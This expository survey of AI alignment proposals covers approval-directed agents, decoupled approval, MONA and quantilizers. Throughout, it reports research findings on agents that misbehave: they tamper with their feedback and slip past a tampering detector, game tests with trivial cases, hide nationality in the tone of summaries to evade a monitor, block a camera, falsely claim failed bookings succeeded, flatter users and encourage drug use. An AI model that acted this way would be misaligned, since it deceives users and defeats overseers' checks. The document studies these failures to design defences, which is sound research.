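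| What guides the agent | Exploits it no longer has a reason to use | Exploits that remain |
|---|---|---|
| The approval it will receive later | None | Altering the score, changing or deceiving the overseer, taking actions the overseer misjudges |
| The present overseer's predicted rating of the action | Altering the score or the overseer afterwards | Taking actions that the overseer, or the model of the overseer, misjudges |
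| The overseer's predicted rating of every internal step | Deliberately searching for misjudged actions | Following a series of steps that the overseer misjudges |

An agent that maximizes Hugh's later approval benefits from anything that raises his eventual rating. It can do good work, hide its failures, or change Hugh until he is easier to please. If the agent instead chooses plans by how Hugh would rate them now, a plan to drug him into giving praise scores badly, because the undrugged Hugh judges it. A plan to deceive him later also scores badly, provided he would understand what the plan involves.

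The second design can easily turn into the first when the agent learns from examples. In one of Christiano's versions, Hugh can rate any past action whenever he likes, and Arthur picks the action he expects to get the highest rating. Arthur compares the actions using a single set of beliefs about the future, so he doesn't give an action extra credit for making Hugh more generous. But Christiano notes that Arthur's predictions depend on what he expects to do himself. If Arthur already expects to manipulate Hugh into praising some action, he will predict a high rating for it, and the expectation can become self-fulfilling.

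Internal approval-direction is meant to address how Arthur searches for actions. To predict Hugh's ratings, Arthur has to decide what to compute, and if he chooses computations because they help him get a high rating, he is still pursuing a goal. Christiano proposes that Arthur instead choose each computation because Hugh would approve of it. Hugh would not approve of searching for actions that he misjudges, so Arthur wouldn't search for them.

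*Abstract approval-direction* distinguishes two ways to judge the internal steps. One gives each step the rating of the final action it leads to, which is the original search broken into pieces. The other gives each kind of step its own rating. Christiano prefers separate ratings, but he warns that if the rules for assigning them are too crude, the system may follow the first standard instead. Some steps also have to go unrated. A program can't check whether Hugh approves of moving data from one register to another, because the check itself requires moving data between registers.

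Hugh can also misjudge internal steps. A terrible action should require several misjudged steps, which makes accidents less likely, but a step like "consider some unusual plans" sounds harmless and could start such a series. Christiano thought the most important open question was whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without internal goal-directed behavior. The experiments described below test only the first two designs.

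### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

An agent *wireheads* when it takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the task. In 2018, the alignment researcher Abram Demski divided this problem into an easy part and a hard part. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, revived the distinction in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026).

In the easy problem, an agent maximizes the output of a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. The agent can rewrite the formula so that it always returns a huge number. The solution is to have the agent evaluate its plans with its current formula. A plan to rewrite the formula then gets a low score, because it achieves nothing that the current formula scores highly.

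In the hard problem, an agent maximizes a person's evaluation and can raise it by manipulating or deceiving the person. Demski saw approval-directed agents as the same solution applied again. The person as they are now evaluates the plan, and because they have not been brainwashed, they give a low score to a plan to brainwash them.

Byrnes finds this appealing but discusses two difficulties that Demski raised. The first is that people can't read the concepts in which an AI system forms its plans, let alone rate billions or trillions of them. A learned substitute has to rate them instead, and sooner or later its judgments will differ from the person's. The analogy with the easy problem is weakest here, because the current utility function is by definition the standard the agent is supposed to meet, while a model of Hugh is only an estimate of that standard. An agent can therefore satisfy the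 model perfectly and still do things Hugh would not approve of.

The other difficulty is that a model of the overseer can't judge unfamiliar plans. An overseer outside the agent can wait to see what it produces, but a model inside the agent's planning has to assess half-formed ideas, such as whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes invented to stand for science that nobody knows yet. The overseer would have no idea what it meant. Christiano's answer was to give overseers AI assistants and improve both together, but Byrnes doubts that those methods would work very well.

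Byrnes thinks the basic idea is still worth saving, because people seem to use it. For example, someone may take pride in being honest because a person they admire values honesty. They would love that person's praise, but they don't want to get it by lying about how honest they are. The lie might win praise later, but the hero they imagine disapproves of it now. Byrnes takes this as evidence that a generally intelligent mind can work this way. He doesn't claim that it solves either difficulty, and the human case has the first one too. He points out that the motivation depends on what someone *believes* their hero values, which may be wrong. A commenter asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is actually good.

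Alignment researcher Alex Turner objects to building any agent that aims for a grader's approval. Others would focus on securing the overseer against attack.

### Decoupled approval

The earliest experiment dealt with tampering, in which an agent interferes with its feedback. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind looked for a practical substitute for having a person rate every action before the agent takes it. Their agents moved around a simulated 3D room collecting apples. The environment stored each agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks in the room, so an agent could change its score by pushing or throwing the blocks.

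One experiment compared ordinary reinforcement learning agents with agents that received an approval score for each action and maximized it one step at a time. A network trained on the true rewards produced the scores, so they were accurate unless an agent interfered.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
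| Approval, one step at a time | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with feedback it cannot tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval and short-sightedness. These agents didn't go out of their way to reach the blocks, because they got no reward for getting into position to tamper later. But they did throw a block if one happened to be near the apples they were collecting.

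Decoupling removed most of the remaining incentive to tamper with feedback. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, the probabilities it uses to choose actions. It carries out one and asks for a rating of the other, then learns only from that rating. If the action it carries out corrupts the feedback, the corruption affects the rating of an unrelated action, so tampering isn't rewarded.

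Let k be the action the agent asks about, δ its true rating, c the corruption, and g the change in the policy that would make k more likely. On average, the agent's policy changes by E[(δ + c)g] = E[δg] + E[c]E[g], where E[cg] equals E[c]E[g] because the agent drew its two actions independently. E[g] is always zero, since an agent can't make all its actions more likely at once, so the average change is E[δg], which depends only on the true ratings.

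The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action the agent might ask about. This fits an agent that presses a button to increase its score, but not "self-aggrandizing" actions, which improve only their own ratings. Persuasion can work this way, as when someone argues that making the argument was right. The method also assumes that the overseer, Hugh, rates actions accurately when his ratings aren't corrupted, so it doesn't protect against actions he simply misjudges.

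An agent that optimizes against a learned evaluator can learn to evade it, as happened with the tampering detector. The detector was a network trained to recognize tampering, and it ended the episode whenever its confidence exceeded 50%. The agent eventually learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. It tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

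### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested Christiano's proposal more fully in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). They wanted to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, using at least two steps that produce the high reward only in combination.

Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches an agent to maximize its current reward plus expected later rewards, so a step that sets up a trick earns credit when the trick succeeds. A MONA agent maximizes only its immediate reward plus an approval score, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. It can still learn long plans, but only those in which each step looks useful to the overseer.

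The researchers prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to influence its current situation and rewards, but not later ones. They note that the current rewards include the approval score, so the agent still has a reason to mislead whoever gives that score.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. By about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for example, it tested its program on a list already in order, then submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. Its reward was high, but it did badly on tests the researchers had kept back. The MONA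 agent earned less reward in training but wrote much better programs.

In the second environment, the agent decided on loan applications. In the constructed data, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality, English or Welsh, but matched their finances only 70% of the time. The agent first summarized the application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

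The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances in gloomier terms when the applicant was English, then to use that tone when deciding. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, its reward dropped sharply. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and the change did not affect its reward. The ordinary agent still used tone in one experiment where the researchers accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality, so the monitor wasn't the reason it hid what it was doing.

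The third environment was a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can score with both boxes. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but fully short-sighted MONA agents did not. When MONA training started from an agent that always cheated, the agent unlearned the cheating. This suggests that MONA works by changing which behavior is rewarded, not just by keeping the agent from discovering the trick.

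These results are consistent across repeated runs, but the researchers built each environment to contain a multi-step trick, and two of the three environments last only two steps. They also point out that MONA removes the training incentive for such tricks but doesn't guarantee that an agent won't use them. An agent could come across the first half of a trick because it looks good on its own. MONA can also miss strategies that are excellent for reasons the overseer can't see.

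### Approval that depends on results

In a further loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgment with a trial run. A frozen copy of the model read the agent's summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval score. The agent was as short-sighted as before, but it learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the frozen model through the tone of the summary. Short-sightedness had prevented this only while approval depended on whether the summary looked good to the overseer, rather than on what happened next.

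Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they rely on results. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task personally. In a less restrictive version, which the researchers usually recommend, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the AI continues the task. An overseer who relies more on results might consult a prediction market, where traders bet on how things will turn out. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality could correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without learning why. The method that relies most on results is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the overseer lets the task run and uses the actual reward.

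This ranking raises a problem for one of Christiano's suggestions. He wanted the imagined Hugh to have every advantage, including hindsight, because a better-informed Hugh makes fewer mistakes. But if Hugh rates an action partly by how well things seemed to turn out, an agent can benefit from making the results look good. A model of Hugh trained on ratings he gave after seeing results would have the same problem.

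All of the MONA experiments used approval from a fixed grader or a calculation. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried a learned overseer in the grid environment. In data released with the original study, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary training, while under MONA with perfect approval it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best learned overseer, the agent also never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and mostly failed to do the task.

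These results are not evidence that a learned overseer is safe. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and an agent that rarely gets one box into the hole is unlikely to manage the harder trick with two. Heath's overseer had also learned from examples labeled as cheating, and subtracted the predicted probability of cheating from its score, whereas real overseers need protection from exploits nobody has labeled yet. Heath describes the results as a small pilot and attributes the failures to too little optimization.

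### Exploits that fit in a single reply

MONA does nothing to stop a single action from earning undeserved approval. In the programming environment, an agent could write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Flattery can also earn undeserved approval in a single message. Farquhar and colleagues expect single-step tricks to be easier to catch, and advise developers to make each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. They also warn that letting the agent explain its action before the overseer rates it can make such tricks more likely.

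The experiments by Williams and Carroll, in which models learned to manipulate simulated users, show how much harm fits into a step or two. Their conversations gave the model only one or two turns. They trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in four settings:

- Users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, liked being encouraged. The model learned to encourage them.
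- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed. The model learned to claim that it had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful and, by design, enjoyed it if they did. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree with even extreme ones.

The model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations at first, and the harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. Training over as many as ten steps became unstable and did not noticeably increase the harm, so limiting how far ahead the model looked would have prevented very little of it.

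These users differ greatly from the Hugh of Christiano's essay. They rated replies immediately, and in the booking case they couldn't see that the tool had failed. A judge who knew what the model knew would have marked down the false claim, and most people given a few hours to think would not approve of a chatbot encouraging drug use. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against maximizing hasty, uninformed approval, but only indirect evidence against maximizing approval on reflection.

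Williams and Carroll tested something closer to a better overseer by having GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. This often reduced the harm. In the booking case, it stopped the model from lying about success, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead. In the drug and politics settings, the judge could recognize most of the harmful replies, yet the model still became harmful by learning from borderline ones that the judge let through. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, so a stronger judge would probably do better. Still, training reinforced the harmful behavior that the judge missed, just as the apple-collecting agent found a way around its detector.

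The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of flattery and toxicity, so these tests missed much of the harmful behavior. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the scores but did little to reduce that behavior. When asked to reason in writing before replying, the models almost always justified harmful replies as being for the user's own good.

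Williams and Carroll think paid raters are somewhat harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the individual rater and can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. An agent that consults a detailed model of one person isn't limited in this way, because that model is the best available guide to what the person will misjudge.

A model of a person can also be easier to please than the person. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared conversations between people and AI models with conversations in which a language model played the user. The AI models were more sycophantic than the users in the real conversations, but less sycophantic than the users in the simulated ones. The simulated users' sycophancy started high and rose further, while real people's rose only slightly. This doesn't show that simulated users give inflated ratings, because agreeing too readily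 in conversation isn't the same as rating too generously. But it is an example of the divergence that Byrnes worries about, in the direction that would help an agent seeking easy approval.

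## The case for limited selection among human-like actions

An approval maximizer chooses the action that the human model rates highest, while an imitator ignores the ratings. A third kind of agent uses the ratings but limits how far they can shift its behavior from what people ordinarily do. Jessica Taylor proposed the best-known design, the *quantilizer*, in 2015 while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by score and samples from the top fraction q.

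MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's paper on the design, gives the example of a system meant to cure cancer. If its goal is badly specified, the system might score well by making some other fatal disease more common. A maximizer would adopt that plan if nothing scored higher, but a quantilizer that starts from human behavior probably wouldn't, because almost no human would. For the same reason, the quantilizer is unlikely to build a maximizer and hand the job over to it, though that would be an easy solution for an agent that only has to reach a certain score.

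### The bound on hidden costs

D(a) is the probability of action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer keeps actions in order of score, highest first, until their combined probability under D reaches q. If the last action would take the total past q, only the part of its probability that fits is counted. The quantilizer then divides each kept probability by q to get Q(a), so that the probabilities add up to 1.

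Let c(a) be the *hidden cost* of an action, the amount by which its score exceeds its true value, and suppose for now that this is never negative. The bound takes two lines to prove:

1. The quantilizer gives each action it keeps a probability of at most D(a)/q and gives the others 0, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action.
2. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

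No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is under imitation, so the expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times that of imitation. This bound holds however bad the human model's ratings are, because the proof doesn't depend on them.

This bound is more reassuring when disasters are rarer in the base distribution. If people cause some disaster once in a billion decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes it at most once in 100 million. If people cause it once in a hundred, the quantilizer could cause it as often as once in ten.

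In the three-action example, the exploit has a modeled approval of 10 and a true value of −100, so its modeled approval overstates its value by 110. Modeled approval does not overstate the value of the other two actions. The top tenth of human behavior consists of only the good action and the exploit. The results for different values of q are as follows.

| q | How often the agent takes the exploit | Expected modeled approval | Expected true value |
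|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.1% | 5.30 | 5.19 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 8.02 | 6.92 |
| 0.05 | 2% | 8.04 | 5.84 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 8.20 | −2.80 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10.00 | −100 |

At q = 0.1, the agent takes the exploit ten times as often as a person would, but it also replaces all the ordinary actions with good ones, and that gain outweighs the loss from the exploit. Below q = 0.1, there are no ordinary actions left to remove, so stricter selection only makes the exploit more common. Between q = 0.1 and q = 0.001, the true value is 8 − 0.108/q, which drops below the imitator's 5.19 when q falls below about 0.038. Modeled approval keeps rising over this range, so a developer who watched only modeled approval would see no reason to stop making selection stricter.

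Mild selection helps here because good actions are a hundred times as common as exploits. If we delete the good action and give its probability to the ordinary one, every value of q below 1 does worse than imitation.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a similar result. Its agent is given a proxy that carries limited information about the true goal. Unless that information is astronomical in amount, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the proxy does worse than one that ignores it. If the agent's capabilities are constrained tightly enough, it can use the same proxy to do better than one that ignores it. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law". Someone still has to find the right setting, and the table shows that there may be little warning before they go past it.

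### Why take exactly the top fraction?

Many rules besides quantilization stay close to human behavior. Suppose a developer wants an agent whose expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the hidden costs turn out to be. Taylor's optimality theorem shows that the quantilizer has the highest expected score of all the agents that meet this condition.

All the hidden harm might lie in a single action, and the developer doesn't know which, so the agent must not give any action more than 1/q times its probability under the base distribution. The quantilizer gets the highest score possible within that limit by giving the maximum allowed probability to the best-scoring action, then to the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

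The theorem assumes that hidden costs are never negative and that the developer knows nothing about which actions have them. According to a comment on *Explained Simply Quantilizers*, an introduction on the online forum LessWrong, the theorem suits situations where a developer can easily specify a policy known to be safe but knows almost nothing about the costs except that they are not negative.

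A developer who knows where hidden costs are likely to lie can do better. Another commenter suggested sampling from the 85th to the 95th percentile instead of the top tenth, since the strangest actions may be at the very top. In the three-action example, skipping the top 0.1% removes the exploit and raises the true value to 8. But if hidden costs are as likely at the 90th percentile as at the 99th, skipping the top lowers the score without changing the bound.

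The same commenter worried that a superintelligent system could fill the top fraction with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous action. That would work if the agent listed the actions itself, but a quantilizer draws them from the base distribution. If people choose an exploit once in a thousand decisions, all its variations together have a probability of one in a thousand under that distribution, however many there are.

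Quantilizers also differ from agents with a KL penalty in that they limit how much likelier each action can become. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* obtains the quantilizer by penalizing the largest factor by which any action becomes likelier. KL divergence instead averages the logarithms of these factors across actions, so one action can become far likelier with little effect on the average.

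### Sampling, best-of-n and filtered demonstrations

A quantilizer takes each action with the probability that a human would take it, given that the action's score is in the top fraction q. If we watched a person make the same decision many times and kept only the best-scoring tenth of their actions, those actions would be distributed like the choices of a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

An easy way to build a quantilizer is to start with a language model trained on human text. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn asks such a model how a good person would accomplish a task and samples from its answers. The program can then keep sampling until an answer scores high enough. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) deploys language models this way, sampling responses until a scoring model rates one below a set level of harm. The average number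 of samples needed is 1 divided by the probability that a response passes, so a threshold that 1% of responses meet takes 100 samples on average.

But with a fixed threshold, q varies by request. It might be 0.5 for an easy request, where half the responses pass, and 0.001 for a hard one, where only one in a thousand does. The bound is therefore weakest on requests where good answers are rare.

Best-of-n is simpler still. An action a can win only if it is among the n draws, which happens with probability at most nD(a), so the expected hidden cost is at most n times that of the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same bound but scores better, because it always picks from the top fraction, whereas best-of-10 has about a 35% chance of drawing nothing from the top tenth. In the three-action example, best-of-10 and the quantilizer with q = 0.1 both take the exploit about 1% of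 the time. But best-of-10 takes the ordinary action 35% of the time, so its average score is 5.88, compared with 6.92 for the quantilizer.

A developer can also do the selection before training, by keeping only the top-scoring tenth of the human demonstrations for the imitator to learn from. A perfect imitator of the filtered demonstrations is a quantilizer with q = 0.1, and it needs only one draw per decision. One of Jermyn's readers pointed out that if each demonstration comes with its score, a model can instead learn from all of them and then generate behavior typical of the top 5%.

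These methods keep every exploit in the data, because an exploit by definition scores well. In Khalifa and colleagues' puzzle experiment, the filter removed only a few percent of attempts, so the share of cheats stayed at about 1.2%. If the puzzles had been so hard that only one attempt in ten passed, the same number of cheats would have made up about 12% of the training data.

Even a prompt can act as a filter. In *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021), the researcher Ryan Carey noted that a language model continuing a prompt can be seen as a quantilizer over human text, with q equal to the chance that a human would have written that prompt. For an unusual prompt, q is tiny, so the quantilizer's guarantee is very weak. Jermyn's prompts ask for a good person, and then for a good and *extremely capable* person, which narrows the selection before any scoring.

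Jermyn concluded that quantilizing adds little to the safety of generative models, since it makes them more dangerous to the extent that it makes them more powerful. It also takes a lot of computing power. A thousand draws give only about ten bits of selection, like choosing correctly between two options ten times, and twenty bits would take about a million draws. He thought a larger model trained for longer would probably be a better use of the computing power. A commenter replied that the fair comparison is with agents that don't start from human-like behavior, on tasks that need little filtering.

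Jermyn is right that the bound always gets worse as q shrinks, but the bound covers only harm, not benefit. At q = 0.1, the agent in the example takes ten times as many exploits as the imitator and still comes out 1.7 points ahead. Stronger selection helps when good actions are common enough to reach before exploits dominate. Jermyn also feared that hard selection would turn up things no human would write, such as the output of a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. That is a flaw in the model's imitation of people, which selection only makes more visible.

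### How repeated selection weakens the bound

Suppose a developer keeps the top tenth of human demonstrations, trains a model on them, keeps the top tenth of that model's output, and trains again. If each model copies its data perfectly, every round multiplies q by 0.1, so two rounds amount to q = 0.01 and three to q = 0.001. In the three-action example, the true value rises from 5.19 to 6.92 after the first round, then falls to −2.8 after the second and −100 after the third. Each model stays within a factor of ten of the one before it but moves further from people.

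One of Jermyn's readers described a training scheme in which a model learns from its own output and the quality it associates with a high score gradually rises. The reader hoped that a model asked for fairly good biology research would get better at it without ever imitating a superhuman biologist, but didn't know whether this would be safer. Jermyn thought gradual improvement was slightly better than asking for superhuman work directly, but that it could still lead continuously from an average human to a very dangerous model.

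The bound also weakens when an agent makes many decisions. If it quantilizes ten decisions separately with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of ten choices can become up to 10^10 times more likely than under the base distribution. If the decisions are independent and their harms simply add up, each expected harm rises at most tenfold, and so does the total. But the total can rise much more when the harm comes from the combination of choices. For example, an agent might write a computer program one bit at a time, where people choose 0 and 1 equally often. No single choice would be unusual, but a million of them could spell out malware that random typing would almost never produce.

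An agent can avoid this by quantilizing whole plans instead of single steps, but then it gains much less. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions, each a choice of a number from 1 to 10, where people choose uniformly and the score is the sum of the ten numbers.

| Method | Average total | Limit on how much likelier a sequence becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 55 | 1 |
| Top tenth of whole sequences | About 71 | 10 |
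| Top tenth of each decision | 100 | 10^10 |

An agent that selects at every step always picks 10, so it gets the perfect total. It is indistinguishable from a maximizer, even though each decision selected only from the top tenth. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

Anyone who can sample and score a language model's answers can build a good approximation of a quantilizer for single answers. LessWrong's encyclopedia-style entry *Quantilization* understates how practical the quantilizer is for this use by calling it more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That description is more accurate for agents that act for days, because the developer would have to sample and score whole courses of action to keep a useful bound.

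### When the score also misses benefits

The analysis so far assumed that the score could overrate an action but never underrate one. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, drops this assumption. An action's true value is its score plus a hidden term, and the developer knows only that the hidden term averages at least −k over human demonstrations. The idea is that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but will then demonstrate it properly.

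The best guarantee depends on what values the hidden term can take:

- If it is never positive, some quantilizer gives the best guarantee, which is its expected score minus k/q.
- If harms have a limit but benefits don't, either imitation or full maximization gives the best guarantee, and quantilizers in between do worse.
- If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

In the first case, the best q can still be 1, which is imitation. For the scores in the three-action example, q = 0.1 gives the best guarantee when k is between 0.002 and about 0.3, and the actual figure is 0.11. A developer who couldn't rule out an average hidden cost of 0.5 would get a better guarantee by imitating.

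The second case favors maximization when the worst possible error is small. If no action could be overrated by more than 2 points, the maximizer in the example would be guaranteed at least 10 − 2 = 8 points. With errors of up to 110 points, it is guaranteed only 10 − 110 = −100.

Human behavior may be acceptable only because large hidden benefits cancel large hidden harms. Suppose people choose each of two actions half the time, one with a hidden benefit of M and the other with a hidden harm of M. The benefits and harms then average to zero. An agent that chooses the harmful action 51% of the time loses 0.02M on average. This loss can be arbitrarily large because M has no upper limit.

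Small hidden benefits can also greatly weaken the guarantee. Suppose the human model underrates the ordinary and good actions by 1 point each. The hidden term can still average −0.11 if the model overrates the exploit by 1,109 points instead of 110. An imitator's expected value is still 5.19. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes the exploit 1% of the time, so its expected value is 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × (10 − 1,109) = −2.08. With these scores, imitation has the best guarantee if the model might underrate actions by more than about 0.2 points.

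That is awkward for agents that rely on modeled approval, because a model of a person will underrate some actions, especially good ones the person wouldn't immediately understand. The calculation assumes the worst arrangement of errors, and a quantilizer may do well under more typical ones. But its guarantee is much weaker than the simple 1/q bound suggests, so a developer would need some evidence about the errors to prefer a quantilizer to imitation.

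Carey also examined agents that maximize the sum of the score and a reward for resembling the demonstrations. Even if there are so many possible actions that each has almost no probability, such an agent always takes the same one. Its choice may look fairly human, but nothing limits the hidden harm it could do.

### Three early experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks, changing each so that the score differed from what the designer wanted.

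| Task | Score the agent received | What the designer wanted | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, a car in a valley between two hills | How far right the car was at each step | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper, a simulated hopping robot | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball, an Atari game | Points in the game | Points, without trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there |

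The human demonstrations were 901 runs of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 games of Video Pinball. Carey ranked them by score and trained neural networks to imitate the top fraction q, with q as low as 0.01. For comparison, one network imitated all the demonstrations, and a reinforcement learning agent maximized the score.

The maximizer got a high score but performed badly on all three tasks, and the quantilizers performed better on each. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation, but the milder ones hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey's abstract says quantilization outperformed the baselines on these tasks, but in Mountain Car and Video Pinball it outperformed only the maximizer.

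These results don't follow the theory closely. Video Pinball was the only task with a guarantee, since its hidden term could only be a penalty, and quantilizing didn't help there. Carey points to two gaps between the theory and the experiments: the agents saw only a sample of human behavior, and they learned only an approximate copy of the best part of it. Both seem to have mattered, given the sample sizes. The top 1% of demonstrations came to about 38 runs in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, where stricter selection did not reliably raise even the score. Stricter selection did raise the score in Mountain Car, so its disappointing performance there looks more like a mild case of the maximizer's problem.

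The experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Carey used small networks, five training runs per agent, and tasks far simpler than the ones developers now give language models. The experiments still show that selecting from human behavior can avoid a maximizer's worst failures even without a guarantee, and that it doesn't necessarily improve on copying the human.

### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with little output?

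Some critics regard the quantilizer as an ordinary maximizer with an output limit. If strategies are strings of random bits, one that takes n bits to describe makes up about 2^−n of the base distribution. A quantilizer with q slightly below 2^−n then does at least as well as the best strategy a maximizer could express in n bits, because everything in the quantilizer's top fraction scores at least as high.

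The argument also works in the other direction. A fixed random number generator can list strategies drawn from the base distribution, and a list a few times 2^n entries long will almost certainly include one in the top 2^−n. A maximizer needs only about n bits to give that strategy's position in the list. So a quantilizer with q of one in a million achieves about as much as a maximizer that can output 20 bits plus a constant. Safety researchers had already considered controlling a powerful system by restricting its output and were not satisfied with that approach. The critics conclude that if quantilizing is the same idea, it has the same weaknesses.

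The reply is that the effect of those bits depends on the base distribution. If it consists of random strategies, there is no reason to expect any of them to be safe. A robot that sends random commands to its motors will almost always twitch, so q must be extremely small before the robot does anything useful, which makes the bound too loose to help. If the base distribution is human behavior, the bits are only used to select among things a person might do. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 is then roughly an imitator whose random choices come from a superintelligence with two bits of output.

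In this setting, the equivalence supports the quantilizer. A maximizer that chooses from a list of 100 sampled human actions is doing best-of-100, so its expected hidden cost is at most 100 times that of imitation, however intelligent it is. But the objection does expose a limit of the bound, which covers only the action chosen and not any harm a powerful search could do while choosing it.

A quantilizer's behavior therefore depends heavily on the base distribution, and a more accurate human model isn't always more useful. If the model predicts that a person will take a certain action with probability 99.9%, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will take it at least 99% of the time, so the score will have almost no effect on the choice. A developer could restore some variety by modeling many people, or one person in slightly different circumstances.

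Sometimes an AI can't do a task the way a human does, as with the block-stacking robot. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not the way a person does. When it tries to imitate a person, it usually fails. If it succeeds only once in a million attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to solve the puzzle reliably, and the bound then allows a hidden cost up to a million times that of the base distribution.

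## Views on which limiting optimization is not the main safeguard

When a task needs as much selection as the Sudoku puzzle, a limit on search gives little protection. Christiano thinks developers must instead build evaluators that can withstand a strong search. Alex Turner thinks nobody will build such an evaluator, and that agents therefore shouldn't aim for a high score from an evaluator at all.

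### Does the evaluator have to withstand search anyway?

In an online discussion of *Against mimicry*, a commenter worried that if the overseer's judgment has a security hole, reinforcement learning with enough computing power will train a model to exploit it. Christiano replied that developers could keep the model close to an imitation of people, as a quantilizer does, or use his meeting-halfway scheme. He thought both were tricky but might help. His bigger concern was that developers would have to fix the security holes anyway.

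One reason not to make limiting optimization the main safeguard is competition. Searching many actions for the highest-scoring one is a good algorithm, and Christiano thinks a system will need to do this after training to keep up with its rivals.

The other reason is that his own method, *iterated amplification*, involves search. A person answers hard questions with help from copies of an AI model. Developers train a new model to do what the person and the copies do together, then use copies of the new model as the next helpers. People search when they solve problems, by thinking of several options and keeping the one they like best. Amplification also strengthens this search, so it can find options that a person misjudges even if nobody trains a model against that person's judgment.

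The commenter answered that a search run by the overseer is probably safer than one run by a training process. The overseer knows what the situation calls for, so they can decide how many options to test and avoid generating ones likely to trigger a flaw. A training process searches without that knowledge, under limits its designer set in advance for every situation.

The three-action example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the overseer draws options from ordinary human behavior, where one in a thousand is an exploit, and takes the one with the highest rating. With 10 options they take the exploit about 1% of the time, and with 1,000 options about 63%. If only one decision in a hundred is hard enough to need 1,000 options and the rest need 10, an overseer who can tell the hard decisions from the rest takes the exploit in about 1.6% of all decisions. A designer who must choose one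 number for every decision needs 1,000 to solve the hard ones, so the rate is about 63% overall. But the overseer also takes the exploit about 63% of the time on the hard decisions, which are the ones for which Christiano wants a better evaluator.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by the research organization FAR AI, gives the commenter some support. It considers "helper" models, which help train or check a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper whose output is its training signal than one whose output has little to do with its goal. At best, iterated amplification might let developers control the optimization pressure and steer it away from inputs that could fool the helper.

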